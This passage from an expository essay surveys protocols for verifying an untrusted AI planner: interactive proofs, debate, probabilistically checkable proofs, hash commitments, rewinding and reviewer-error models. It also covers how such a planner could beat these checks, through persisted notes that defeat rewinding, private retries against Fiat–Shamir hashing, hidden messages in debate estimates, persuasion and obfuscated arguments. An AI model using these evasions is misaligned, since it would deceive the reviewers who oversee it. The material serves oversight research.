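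Many plans have both single points of failure and less critical parts. A reviewer can check each single point of failure directly and sample the rest. To do this, the reviewer needs to know which answers matter, and can find out by questioning the planner. The rule that combines the answers is an ordinary formula with the answers as its variables. The claim "no change to 500 of these answers would alter the result" therefore covers every scenario without involving an oracle, and the sumcheck protocol applies.

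Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in practice, and they list which realistic tasks are robust as an open question. Their verifier also needs a description of the whole computation, even though it is too weak to carry it out. In plan review, the reviewer and planner must therefore have already agreed on which questions the plan depends on and how the answers combine. Reviewers often ask an AI system for a plan because they don't know these things.

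### A second planner on the other side

Another approach is to add a competing prover. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge.

A planner working alone has no reason to mention the one combination of features that the safety officer would reject, but an opponent who gains from refuting the claim will. The judge then asks the officer one question. Claims about how a plan can respond to events work similarly. For example, a planner might claim that whatever the weather does on each of 20 days, the manager can choose crews so that the officer will be satisfied at the end. The opponent chooses the weather on day one, the planner chooses the crew, and they continue in turn through day 20. Afterward, the judge describes the result to the officer. If the claim is true, the planner can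 always choose crews that satisfy the officer, and if it is false, the opponent can always choose weather that prevents this.

Debate between two competing provers of unlimited power can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result relativizes, meaning it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. The judge doesn't need polynomials, because it asks only about a situation that could really happen, and it doesn't need to toss coins, because the opposing prover finds the bad scenario.

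Chen and colleagues point out that debate between two systems works only if the systems have the same abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them argues for the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of one model could also overlook the same hazard.

The original version of debate required debaters that could work through an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and co-authors reduce the honest debater's work to a polynomial number. In their simplest protocol, one system writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is. But people must be able to check the reasoning in full given enough time, and an AI system may reach a conclusion that it can't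 set out that way.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors extend this to judgments that vary. Suppose a planner leaves a study out of a review on whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates that three in four raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If the opponent objects, raters judge that one study, and the planner wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three in four. Small errors in many such estimates can add up, so the protocol requires that shifting every probability by some amount shifts the final result by at most *K* times as much. Having an opponent doesn't remove the need for this other kind of robustness. The number of judgments is constant but large. With the figures in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples even when *K* is 1.

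In Li and colleagues' protocol, the planner loses if the opponent objects that an argument is too sensitive. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim to dispute, and the debate moves to the evidence for that sub-claim. With two-thirds majorities at five levels of evidence, an opponent who picks at random from the planner's supporting list has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, even though 99 sub-claims per level give over nine billion there. Li and colleagues also prove that, as long as human judgment remains an oracle, no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer queries, and a debater may have to make these queries itself. Finding an existing flaw can therefore be too much work for an honest opponent.

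### Twenty bits and an expert opponent

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. When one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other disputes one of them, the judge reads the disputed step's number, its result, and the two results it depends on. This takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a calculation with *m* steps, or 33 bits for a billion steps. The paper concludes that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, or around 20 bits for a million-bit input.

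Twenty bits is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of such an input. If the calculation has a trillion steps, the method takes 43 bits. The method's count is tiny in either case, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how questions to a human oracle would change it. The count also leaves out effort, since most of the 33 bits are the address of a step, and an expert could need a day to judge that step if it is a claim like "the ground will bear this load".

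A judge who reads 33 bits learns the right answer only if the opponent looked for the mistake and pointed to it. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger stresses that the complexity class assigned to a method like debate describes which answers are correct when the systems play optimally, not whether a person could verify them. The judge of the 20-day debate sees one sequence of weather and crews, and the planner may have won because its claim is true or because the opponent played badly. If the transcript alone proved the claim, however the two had played, it would be a certificate, and deciding such claims would be in NP.

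Questioning a single planner doesn't depend on any player's skill, but if the plan's outcome depends on an oracle, such as human judgment or facts about the world, the plan usually has to be robust. Debate can handle the fragile plans that a single planner can't prove, but only if the opponent is skilled enough.

### Samples from the world

Questioning can still help when a reviewer can't choose which cases to ask about and can only observe what happens, such as which customers complain or which deliveries arrive late.

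Suppose a planner claims that complaints come evenly from a million customers. Among 1,000 random complaints, a reviewer should then find an average of half a pair from the same customer. If the complaints actually come evenly from only 10,000 customers, the average is 50 pairs. A sample of 1,000 is therefore enough to expose the false claim, even though it covers at most a thousandth of the claimed customers. This works because the planner's claim is specific enough for the reviewer to calculate how many pairs to expect. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum proved in 2022 that, for a large family of properties, such as how many different customers complain, a reviewer who questions an untrusted prover needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the square root of the number of possibilities. Without a prover, some of these properties take nearly as many samples as there are possibilities.

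Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which applies the idea to machine learning. For example, a planner might propose a rule for predicting late deliveries and claim that no rule of an agreed type does much better. The reviewer can estimate how often the rule is wrong from a modest sample, but the claim also covers every other rule of that type. For some types of rule, a reviewer who questions the planner can check the claim with far fewer samples than it would take to find a good rule alone.

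The reviewer has to collect these samples or trust whoever does, and the samples describe only the period they come from. A rule that passes on last year's deliveries may fail once the plan changes which suppliers the firm uses.

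## Holding the planner to answers fixed before the questions

In the warehouse example, the planner had to fix all 10,000 answers before the reviewer picked the 40 to check. For some claims, random questions achieve nothing without that step. Suppose four jobs all conflict with one another, and a planner claims to have scheduled them in three shifts without a conflict. This is impossible, because at least two of the four must share a shift. The reviewer picks one of the six pairs at random and asks which shift each job is in. A planner that makes up its answers after hearing the question can reply "morning" and "evening" every time and never get caught.

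If the planner had written down a shift for every job beforehand, at least one of the six pairs would share a shift, and each random question would find it at least one time in six. The planner would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 26 questions. (With four jobs, the reviewer would simply read the list. The difference matters when the list is too long to read.)

A written plan can't answer questions, but its wording stays the same whichever part the reviewer checks, whereas a planner in an interview can fit its answers to the questions. Complexity theorists and cryptographers have found several ways to let the reviewer choose the questions while keeping the answers fixed in advance.

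### Reading a few random bits of a long proof

A prover can rewrite any NP certificate as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer, redundant text that the verifier checks by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. According to Goldreich, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of bits read.

Random reading works badly on an ordinary document. A schedule for 40 jobs may have to satisfy 780 rules, one for each pair of jobs. If it breaks a single rule, a reviewer who checks one rule at random has a 1 in 780 chance of finding the mistake. The planner therefore has to write the schedule in an error-spreading code, in which any change to the schedule changes a large share of the encoded text.

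Take three jobs, A, B and C, which all conflict with one another. The planner claims to have divided them between a day shift and a night shift, which is also impossible. Suppose it puts A and C on nights and B on days. For every group of jobs, it writes 1 if the number of night jobs in the group is odd and 0 if it is even:

| Group | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
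| Entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving one job to the other shift changes four of the eight entries. With 40 jobs, any two different schedules still differ in exactly half of the entries.

If A and B are in different shifts, the entry for A, B must be 1, and the same goes for the other two pairs. The reviewer tosses a coin for each of the three rules and adds up the rules whose coins come up heads. Suppose these are the rules for A, B and for A, C. Together they require an even total, in which A counts twice and drops out, so the entry for B, C should be 0. But it is 1, so the reviewer rejects.

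If a schedule breaks a rule, half of all possible coin results expose it. Each set of rules that leaves out a particular broken rule can be paired with the same set plus that rule, and exactly one set in each pair gives a wrong total. This holds for any number of rules, so with 780 rules, one entry of the coded text catches a single broken rule with probability 1/2 instead of 1/780.

The planner could also fill in the table with entries that match no schedule. To check, the reviewer picks two groups of jobs at random and looks up their entries, along with the entry for the group of jobs that belong to exactly one of them. The first two entries should add up to the third, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. If at least a tenth of the entries would have to change before the table matched a schedule, the table fails each test at least a tenth of the time, and its chance of passing 50 tests is at most about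 0.5%.

If less than a tenth of the entries would have to change, the reviewer can avoid relying on any particular entry. They look up a random group, then the group of jobs that are in either the random group or the group they want but not both, and add the two results. Each attempt to expose a broken rule then succeeds at least 40% of the time, so the probability that ten attempts all fail is at most about 0.6%. The whole check requires reading 170 entries, however many jobs there are.

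A computer can settle rules of this simple kind without help. Harder rules contain an "and", as in "if A and B are both on nights, C is on days". For these, the planner has to supply a second table covering products of two jobs' values, but the number of entries to read still doesn't depend on the number of jobs.

The text needs 2^40 entries for 40 jobs, or 137 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk, but 60 jobs need 144 petabytes. The PCP theorem of 1992 cut the length to a polynomial in the length of the claim while keeping the number of bits to read fixed. The theorem's proof uses polynomials as a code. For example, a planner can treat ten numbers as the values at 0 to 9 of a polynomial of degree at most 9, and write down its values at all 97 points modulo 97. Changing one of the ten numbers changes at least 88 of the 97 values, because two different polynomials of that degree agree at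 no more than nine points.

A reader who samples a fixed document at random can therefore check results that a summary can't establish. If the planner turns the record of its whole calculation into a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a false result makes a large share of the possible checks fail, so a few random checks are very likely to catch it.

### Keeping a fingerprint of the text

The reviewer can also leave a long text with the planner and keep only a short fingerprint of it, which cryptographers call a commitment. A common way to make one is a hash tree, which repeatedly combines two values into one. For example, a toy hash tree could combine *a* and *b* into 10*a* + 7*b* + 5 modulo 97, and the planner's answers could be the shifts of four jobs: 3, 1, 2 and 1.

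1. The planner combines the first two answers into 30 + 7 + 5 = 42 and the last two into 20 + 7 + 5 = 32.
2. It combines 42 and 32 into 420 + 224 + 5 = 649, which is 67 modulo 97, and sends the reviewer 67.
3. The reviewer asks for the third answer. The planner sends 2, along with the fourth answer, 1, and the number 42.
4. The reviewer computes 32 from 2 and 1, then 67 from 42 and 32, and accepts the answer.

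If the planner changes the third answer to 3 and sends the rest as before, the reviewer gets 40 instead of 67 and rejects. But with this toy rule, the planner could also replace 42 in step 3 with 35 and get 67 again. Real systems use a hash function with a 256-bit output, for which nobody knows how to find such a substitute.

A tree over 10,000 answers has 14 levels, so each answer comes with 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. For the 137-gigabyte table, each answer would come with 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Joe Kilian combined hash trees with PCPs in 1992. In his protocol, the prover writes a PCP, sends only its fingerprint, and then reveals the few places the verifier picks.

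A hash commitment protects the reviewer only if the planner can't break the hash function, and an AI planner might find attacks that no person has found. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi (2026), cites AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken cryptography based on elliptic curves. Hash trees don't use elliptic curves, but some other commitments do. If the plan is short enough to send, the reviewer can keep a copy instead of relying on cryptography.

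### Copies of the planner that cannot talk to each other

The proof that Noam Nisan e-mailed to his friends in 1989 needed several provers who couldn't communicate. Keeping provers separate also lets a reviewer hold each of them to fixed answers. In the example with four jobs and three shifts, the reviewer runs two separate copies of the planner. The reviewer asks the first copy about both jobs in a random pair, and the second about one of those two, also picked at random. The reviewer rejects if the first copy puts both jobs in the same shift, or if the copies disagree about the job they were both asked about.

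The second copy hears about only one job, so it can't fit its answer to the pair. Its possible answers form a fixed list of four shifts, one for each job, and at least two jobs share a shift. The reviewer picks such a pair with probability at least 1/6. The first copy must then name two different shifts, which contradicts the list for at least one of the jobs, and the chance that the reviewer asked the second copy about that job is at least 1/2. Each round therefore catches the planner with probability at least 1/12, and the chance that 60 rounds all miss it is at most about 0.5%. The copies may agree on any strategy beforehand and, unlike debaters, can both work towards the same false verdict.

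Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that a verifier with two or more separated provers can check exactly the problems in NEXP, those whose "yes" answers have a certificate of up to exponential length. An example is deciding whether a rulebook with one entry for each of 2^300 situations can be filled in without conflicts, when a short formula determines which entries conflict. Nobody could write the rulebook down, but two provers with enough computing power could answer questions about single entries. A verifier can also check every problem in NEXP using a PCP, if the PCP may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, the class of problems a verifier can check by questioning a single prover, and is probably larger.

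### Restoring the planner to an earlier state

An operator can save an AI model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to define the rewindable interactive proof, in which the verifier may return the prover to any earlier point and continue from there. Completeness is defined as usual. Soundness is required only against provers the verifier can rewind, whose replies depend on nothing but the messages in their own branch of the conversation.

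Suppose the planner has finished a schedule and the reviewer saves its state. The reviewer asks for the shift of job 1, restores the state, and asks for the shift of job 2. The second reply depends only on the saved state and the question about job 2, because the restored planner has no record of the question about job 1. The same is true of every question the reviewer might have asked. From the moment the reviewer saves the state, the replies form a fixed list with one entry per question, even if the planner never wrote that list down. (If the planner uses random numbers, the saved state has to include them.)

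The reviewer can therefore use proofs that rely on long fixed texts without receiving the texts. A false claim passes no more often than it would if the planner had sent the text. Using separate copies of the planner is less efficient, because the reviewer has to check one copy's answers against the other's. If a proof has 100 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, Guan and colleagues' general bound allows its two-copy version to accept a false claim up to 99.3% of the time per run. The reviewer then needs 689 runs to guarantee an error below 1%, compared with five runs when rewinding a single planner.

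The method applies to robust computations, whose result stays correct even if a small share of the answers from people or databases are wrong. As in the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the reviewer's software checks a proof and then compares a random sample of those answers with the real source. With rewinding, the planner fixes a single coded text that records every step and answer, and the software recovers the sampled questions and answers from it.

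If the result still holds when 5% of the answers are wrong, each run samples 36 questions and accepts a false result at most a third of the time, even if the planner has unlimited computing power. The software has to read the description of the computation once. After that, its running time depends, up to logarithmic factors, only on the lengths of the input and output and on how robust the result is to wrong answers.

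In the experiment, a small neural network guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels of its picture, and was right for 59.4% of random selections of pixels. The computation ran the network on as many as 2^26 (67 million) random selections from one picture and reported whether more than half of the guesses named a given digit. With a 2^−40 chance of error, the verifier queried the network a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation from about seven million selections on, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

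The test was easy because Guan and colleagues picked pictures on which the vote wasn't close. A typical result would have stayed the same even with 30% wrong answers. If a result could tolerate only 5%, the same chance of error would take about 555 questions. The researchers also point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. The method becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, which the experiment didn't test.

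The guarantee fails if the planner has storage that the reviewer doesn't restore. Suppose the planner writes "asked about job 1, said morning" to a file before the reviewer restores its state. It can then read the file and answer "evening" for job 2, and the impossible schedule with three shifts passes every time. Restoring also takes work that the analysis doesn't count, because a real model's state has to be copied for every question.

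### Letting a hash function supply the questions

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the reviewer's random draws, which a third party would have to take on trust, with a hash function. The prover computes each question itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the construction job, the planner would hash its claim of five failures together with its first answer, X + 2, and use the result modulo 97 in place of the reviewer's 10. It would continue this way to the end and publish all its answers. Anyone can recompute the hashes and repeat the checks, so the published answers serve as a static certificate.

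Combining this with a hash tree over a long coded text gives a succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG. "Argument" means that the proof system is sound only against provers with limited computing power. SNARGs are used in practice, mainly in blockchains.

With a hash function, the planner can test answers in private before submitting any. In a live interview, the planner that claimed three failures had at most a 3.1% chance of getting that false claim accepted. There are 96 false first answers that pass the first check, and each agrees with the true answer at one number. The planner can now try them all, and has about a 63% chance that at least one hashes to the number where it agrees with the true answer. If none does, the planner can vary its later answers too.

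A SNARG therefore needs a far smaller chance of error than an interview does. If the chance of error were 2^−40, a planner making a billion attempts a second would get a false proof accepted in about 18 minutes on average. Flock, a recent SNARG, is designed to withstand about 2^128 attempts. When Guan and colleagues replaced Flock's hash functions with rewinding, an error of about 2^−42 was enough, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per interview. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

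The method also assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers, although it is a fixed program that anyone can read. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) explains that some protocols were known to be secure with an ideal random function and insecure with every real hash function, but that researchers had designed them to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same weakness in a natural protocol that was already in use, the layered protocol from "Interactive Proofs for Muggles". According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for every hash function there is a circuit, dependent on that function, for which the non-interactive version accepts a false statement.

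The attack uses a computation that includes the hash function among its steps, so while running it can work out the random point that the hash function will supply for the first check. It then produces an output that differs from the one the planner claims but whose polynomial has the same value at that point, so the check passes. The live protocol is safe from this attack because no computation can predict the reviewer's dice roll.

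Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the affected cases "still highly contrived", but adds that general proofs of security for the method are now impossible. Contrived computations are a worry in plan review because the untrusted planner may write them. Fenzi extends the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement, and shows that whoever controls the program can get false statements accepted. Fenzi's proven remedy is to compute the first question from the generated statement instead of from the program.

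If a hash of a prose plan's text decides which pages to audit, the planner can reword the plan until the hash picks only pages without false statements. Suppose 20 of a plan's 100 pages contain false statements and the reviewer audits 30. If the reviewer draws those 30 at random after the planner submits the plan, the audit misses all 20 about once in 3,300 reviews. But if a hash chooses the pages and 16 sentences could each be worded in two ways, the planner has 65,536 versions to choose from, and about 20 of them would pass the audit.

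### Prose plans and planners that keep notes

In the examples above, every answer is a definite value, such as a shift or a number, but prose can leave details open. Suppose a planner commits to the sentence "the crew will stop work in high wind". The sentence is then fixed, but the planner can still decide after hearing the question whether 40 km/h counts as high. Two honest copies of a planner may also settle an open detail differently, and the reviewer can't tell this from a lie. The planner therefore needs to settle the details before the review, in a numbered record with one definite value per entry, and write the prose from that record.

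| Method | What the reviewer needs | If the planner keeps notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coded text (PCP) | A formal claim, software, and a text that the planner can't alter | No effect |
| Hash tree | The fingerprint, before drawing any questions | No effect |
| Separate copies | No channel between the copies during the review | Notes that both copies can read remove the guarantee |
| Rewinding | Control of the machine that the planner runs on | Notes that survive the restoration remove the guarantee |
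| Fiat–Shamir | A formal claim, and trust in the hash function | No effect, but the planner can retry in private |

An AI planner on a long project usually needs to keep notes and use files, calendars and messages. To rewind such a planner, the reviewer would have to restore or cut off everything it can write to, including a supplier's inbox if it can send e-mail. A reviewer who uses the planner as an online service controls none of this, but can resend the same conversation up to a chosen point and change only the last question. This works like rewinding if the service stores nothing between the two requests and any random numbers stay the same, but the reviewer has to take the provider's word for that.

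For most plans, it is simpler to ask for the numbered record, keep a copy, and only then pick entries to check at random. This takes no cryptography and works equally well if the planner keeps notes. But a plain record isn't encoded to spread errors across many entries, so random checks can easily miss a few false ones.

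## When the reviewer makes mistakes or the planner cannot explain itself

Drawing entries from a numbered record only helps if the reviewer reads them correctly. The classical theory assumes that the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes and that the honest prover can always answer its questions. But human reviewers make mistakes, and AI planners sometimes cannot answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace both assumptions with probabilities and work out which guarantees still hold.

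### Reviewing a conference schedule

In their main example, a language model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. This means that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or room. Suppose the schedule lists Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and for a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser asks whether Lee can attend both, the model points to the two entries, and the organiser can quickly see from the times that they overlap.

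A schedule with ten sessions has 100 such requirements: one availability check per session, plus a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. The organiser lists them before the conversation starts, so that the model's answers can't change the list, and then draws requirements at random. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, each draw has a 99% chance of missing it. Zhang and colleagues call the upper limit on this chance the false-pass bound, *q*, which is 0.99 here.

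The false-pass bound assumes that the organiser compares the times correctly. Let *c* be a lower limit on the probability that they do. The organiser exposes a flaw whenever the draw hits it and they compare the times correctly, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). A flawed schedule therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.99, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991.

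To decide when to accept, the organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-acceptance rate they will tolerate, so the threshold is 20 for δ = 5%. If the organiser runs out of time first, they reject.

With a better check, where *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.95, the divisor is 0.525. The scores after successive passes are then 1.9, 3.6, 6.9, 13.2 and 25.1, so the organiser accepts after the fifth pass.

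The first theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the planner answers. If the schedule is flawed, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that never favours the gambler. Each check either reduces the score to zero or multiplies it, and on average the score is no higher after the check than before. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The organiser can also look at the score after every check and stop as soon as it is high enough, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

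The second theorem covers true claims. It assumes that an honest planner gives an adequate answer, for example by citing the right record, with probability at least *a*. If the organiser needs *K* passes and has time for *K* rounds, they accept a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*)^*K*.

### How often a check catches a flaw

For the schedule, the two theorems' requirements conflict. With one flaw among 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is 0.9^332, which is less than one in a quadrillion. An organiser with time for only 20 checks can't reach that score and so rejects every schedule.

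The next table gives the same arithmetic for other checks, with a 5% false-acceptance target and a planner that always answers adequately.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a flaw | Reviewer's reliability (*c*) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 332 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 302 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 31 | 20% |
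| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 5 | 77% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.95 | 2 | 90% |

The last column contains lower bounds, which allow for every reviewer mistake leading to a rejection. In practice, an organiser who misreads a time will often still conclude, correctly, that two sessions don't overlap. If the reviewer's only mistakes were missed conflicts, a sound schedule would pass every time, but the reviewer can't count on that without evidence about what kind of mistakes they make.

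Part of the problem is that the protocol rejects a plan after a single failure. Tolerating a few failures helps, as it did with the specialists' judgments about the warehouse. If each check exposes a flaw half the time and *c* is 0.95, a flawed plan fails at least 47.5% of its checks on average, while a sound one fails at most 5%. A reviewer who tolerates two failures in 12 checks therefore passes a flawed plan at most 2.9% of the time and a sound one at least 98% of the time. With five checks and no failures allowed, those figures are 4.0% and 77%.

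Tolerating failed checks doesn't help, though, because a flawed schedule may fail as few as 0.9% of its checks, while a sound one may fail as many as 10% through the organiser's own mistakes. A sound schedule could therefore look worse than a flawed one, and no rule for counting failures can separate them. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list. One pass finds a single flaw at least 90% of the time. Two passes take 200 checks instead of 332 and find it at least 99% of the time, if *c* = 0.9 also holds on the second reading.

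Only random questions provide guaranteed evidence, so following hunches makes the review longer. If the organiser chooses questions at random in only a fifth of the rounds and otherwise pursues whatever looks suspicious, they need 1,663 passes.

### Checks that catch half of all flaws

Sometimes a reviewer can design a check that exposes any flaw at least half the time. Suppose a planner has to supply two building sites. The houses come in two types, and type 1 needs 1 tonne of steel and 3 of timber, while type 2 needs 2 of steel and 4 of timber. Site A gets 5 houses of type 1 and 7 of type 2, and site B gets 6 and 8. The planner reports these totals:

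| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 19 | 22 |
| Timber | 43 | 51 |

The reviewer tosses a coin for each site and adds up only the sites whose coins come up heads. If both coins come up heads, the total is 11 houses of type 1 and 15 of type 2, which need 33 + 60 = 93 tonnes of timber. The planner's table gives 43 + 51 = 94, because it lists 51 tonnes for site B, which needs only 50. The reviewer catches this mistake whenever site B's coin comes up heads.

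In larger tables too, at least half of all coin results expose a mistake, however many sites there are, as with the random sums of scheduling rules in a coded text. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in 1977 for checking the product of two tables of numbers, and the planner has multiplied two tables here.

Zhang and colleagues use it to ask whether a reviewer should make several small checks or one large one. The tables are 20 by 20, and the reviewer wants to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

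| | One full multiplication | Five random sums |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reviewer's effort per check | All | A fifth |
| Assumed chance of doing a check correctly | 93.8% | About 99% |
| Wrong result accepted | At most 6.2% | At most 3.3% |
| Right result accepted | At least 93.8% | At least 91.1% |
| Meets both targets | No | Yes |

Multiplying the tables in full is an exact check, but the reviewer may make a mistake. Each small check is weaker, but the chance that all five miss an error is small because the individual chances multiply. However, the reviewer can give less effort to each small check, and a correct result has to pass all five. Each one therefore has to be reliable about 99% of the time, whereas the single large check only has to reach 95%. Splitting the work helps only if it makes each check easy enough for the reviewer to meet this higher standard.

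The margin is thin even in this example. With four sums, the reviewer would accept a wrong result up to 6.5% of the time, and with six, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct result would fall below 90%. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it alone would meet both targets. A more expert reviewer could also erase the advantage of small checks. Nobody has measured these reliabilities with human reviewers, and the paper's simulations use language models on both sides.

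The reviewer can also add up the figures for randomly chosen sites in a finished table without asking the planner anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows that small checks help, but not whether a conversation adds anything to the same evidence on a page.

Finally, the 5% applies to one claim and one review. If the planner revises a rejected plan, a new review starts, and the theorems don't limit the error over all the attempts. A planner that submits 14 flawed plans, each with a 5% chance of being accepted, gets at least one accepted about half the time. The reviewer can prevent this by tightening the threshold with each submission, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The total chance of accepting a flawed plan then stays below 5% however often the planner tries.

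### Messages that change how the reviewer works

An algorithm treats the prover's messages as data. A message can contain a false number, but it can't make the algorithm tired or persuade it to skip a step, so the soundness guarantee covers every possible message. A message to a human reviewer can also affect how well they check it.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, this would show up as a lower value of *c*. Suppose a reviewer expects to make five checks with a reliability of 0.95, each of which exposes a flaw half the time when done correctly. If the planner answers so confusingly that the reliability falls to 0.7, a flawed plan passes up to 11.6% of the time instead of 4%, and the reviewer has no way to notice. The theorem requires a value of *c* that holds at every point in the conversation and against every planner, including one whose answers are accurate but hard to check. An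 average success rate from a trial with cooperative planners doesn't establish such a value.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

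Changing someone's opinion on a public issue is different from getting a false calculation past them, so the result doesn't show how often a reviewer would approve a bad plan. But the source of the advantage matters for plan review. Hackenburg and colleagues trace it to the amount of information the systems could produce quickly. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and length.

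This is a reason to keep the planner's answers short and in a fixed form. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a message over the agreed length ends the review with a rejection. In the schedule example, the planner could answer with two entry numbers, and software could display the two records side by side. This would leave the planner little room to argue and make the comparison easier for the organiser.

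A planner may also influence the reviewer even when all its statements are acceptable and the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can use evidence that points towards neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked about the cause. Many sets of correct statements would win the debate, and the debater can choose among them.

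They study this in the version of debate by Brown-Cohen and his co-authors in which one system estimates probabilities and the other objects to estimates that are too far off. Suppose the true probability at every step is 50%, and the second system objects only to errors of more than 5 percentage points. The first system can then report 52% at every step to convey "maintenance" or 48% to convey "bad weather" without drawing an objection. The protocol draws a random yes or no from each reported probability. After 1,000 steps, the record has about 520 yeses in the first case and 480 in the second, so someone who checks only whether the total is above or below 500 can identify the message about 90% of the time.

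Holland and colleagues prove that, in their model, information of this kind can build up over the rounds until it reveals a substantial share of the hidden message, while the system's chance of winning hardly changes. Their partial remedy lets the opponent also object when the estimates lean in the same direction over many rounds. An honest system then still wins at least 60% of the time, and one whose estimates lean noticeably wins less than 1%. The remedy requires more work from the verifier and limits only this way of sending a message. The results measure how much information the record contains and involve no human subjects, so they don't show how far a person's beliefs would move.

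The sumcheck protocol gives a planner no such freedom, because exactly one polynomial correctly answers each question. A planner has a choice only when questions allow several acceptable answers, as questions in ordinary language nearly always do.

### Good plans without a checkable reason

The guarantee for true claims also depends on the planner. If a planner gives adequate answers only 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8), and the reviewer needs five passes with *c* = 0.95, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound plan falls from 77% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues note that without a justified value for *a*, there is no useful guarantee. The limit on accepting false claims still holds, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the planner's answers.

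An honest planner may fail to answer because it doesn't have a reason that the reviewer can check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes between knowing something by reasoning step by step and knowing it by learning from many examples. A planner that has processed records of thousands of building sites may correctly predict that the ground on a new site will be too soft for heavy machinery in March. There may be no short chain of steps behind this prediction, just as an experienced foreman may be right about the ground without being able to say why.

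Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can be justified in having 90% confidence in an answer far more often than they can write down an argument for it that a layperson could verify in a reasonable time. Some of the expert's concepts rest on experience, and an argument that avoids them may be enormously long. A planner's explanation may also not be its actual reason. An honest planner may have to construct a new argument for the reviewer, and this argument could contain mistakes that did not affect the original prediction.

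A reviewer who rejects every claim that lacks a checkable argument will send back some good plans, but one who accepts merely plausible arguments may approve bad ones.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human judges and debaters, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can quickly show is not prime, although nobody knows its factors.

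Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no smaller factors. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to know something about the factors to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps halving the ranges, ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, at most two of which are false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

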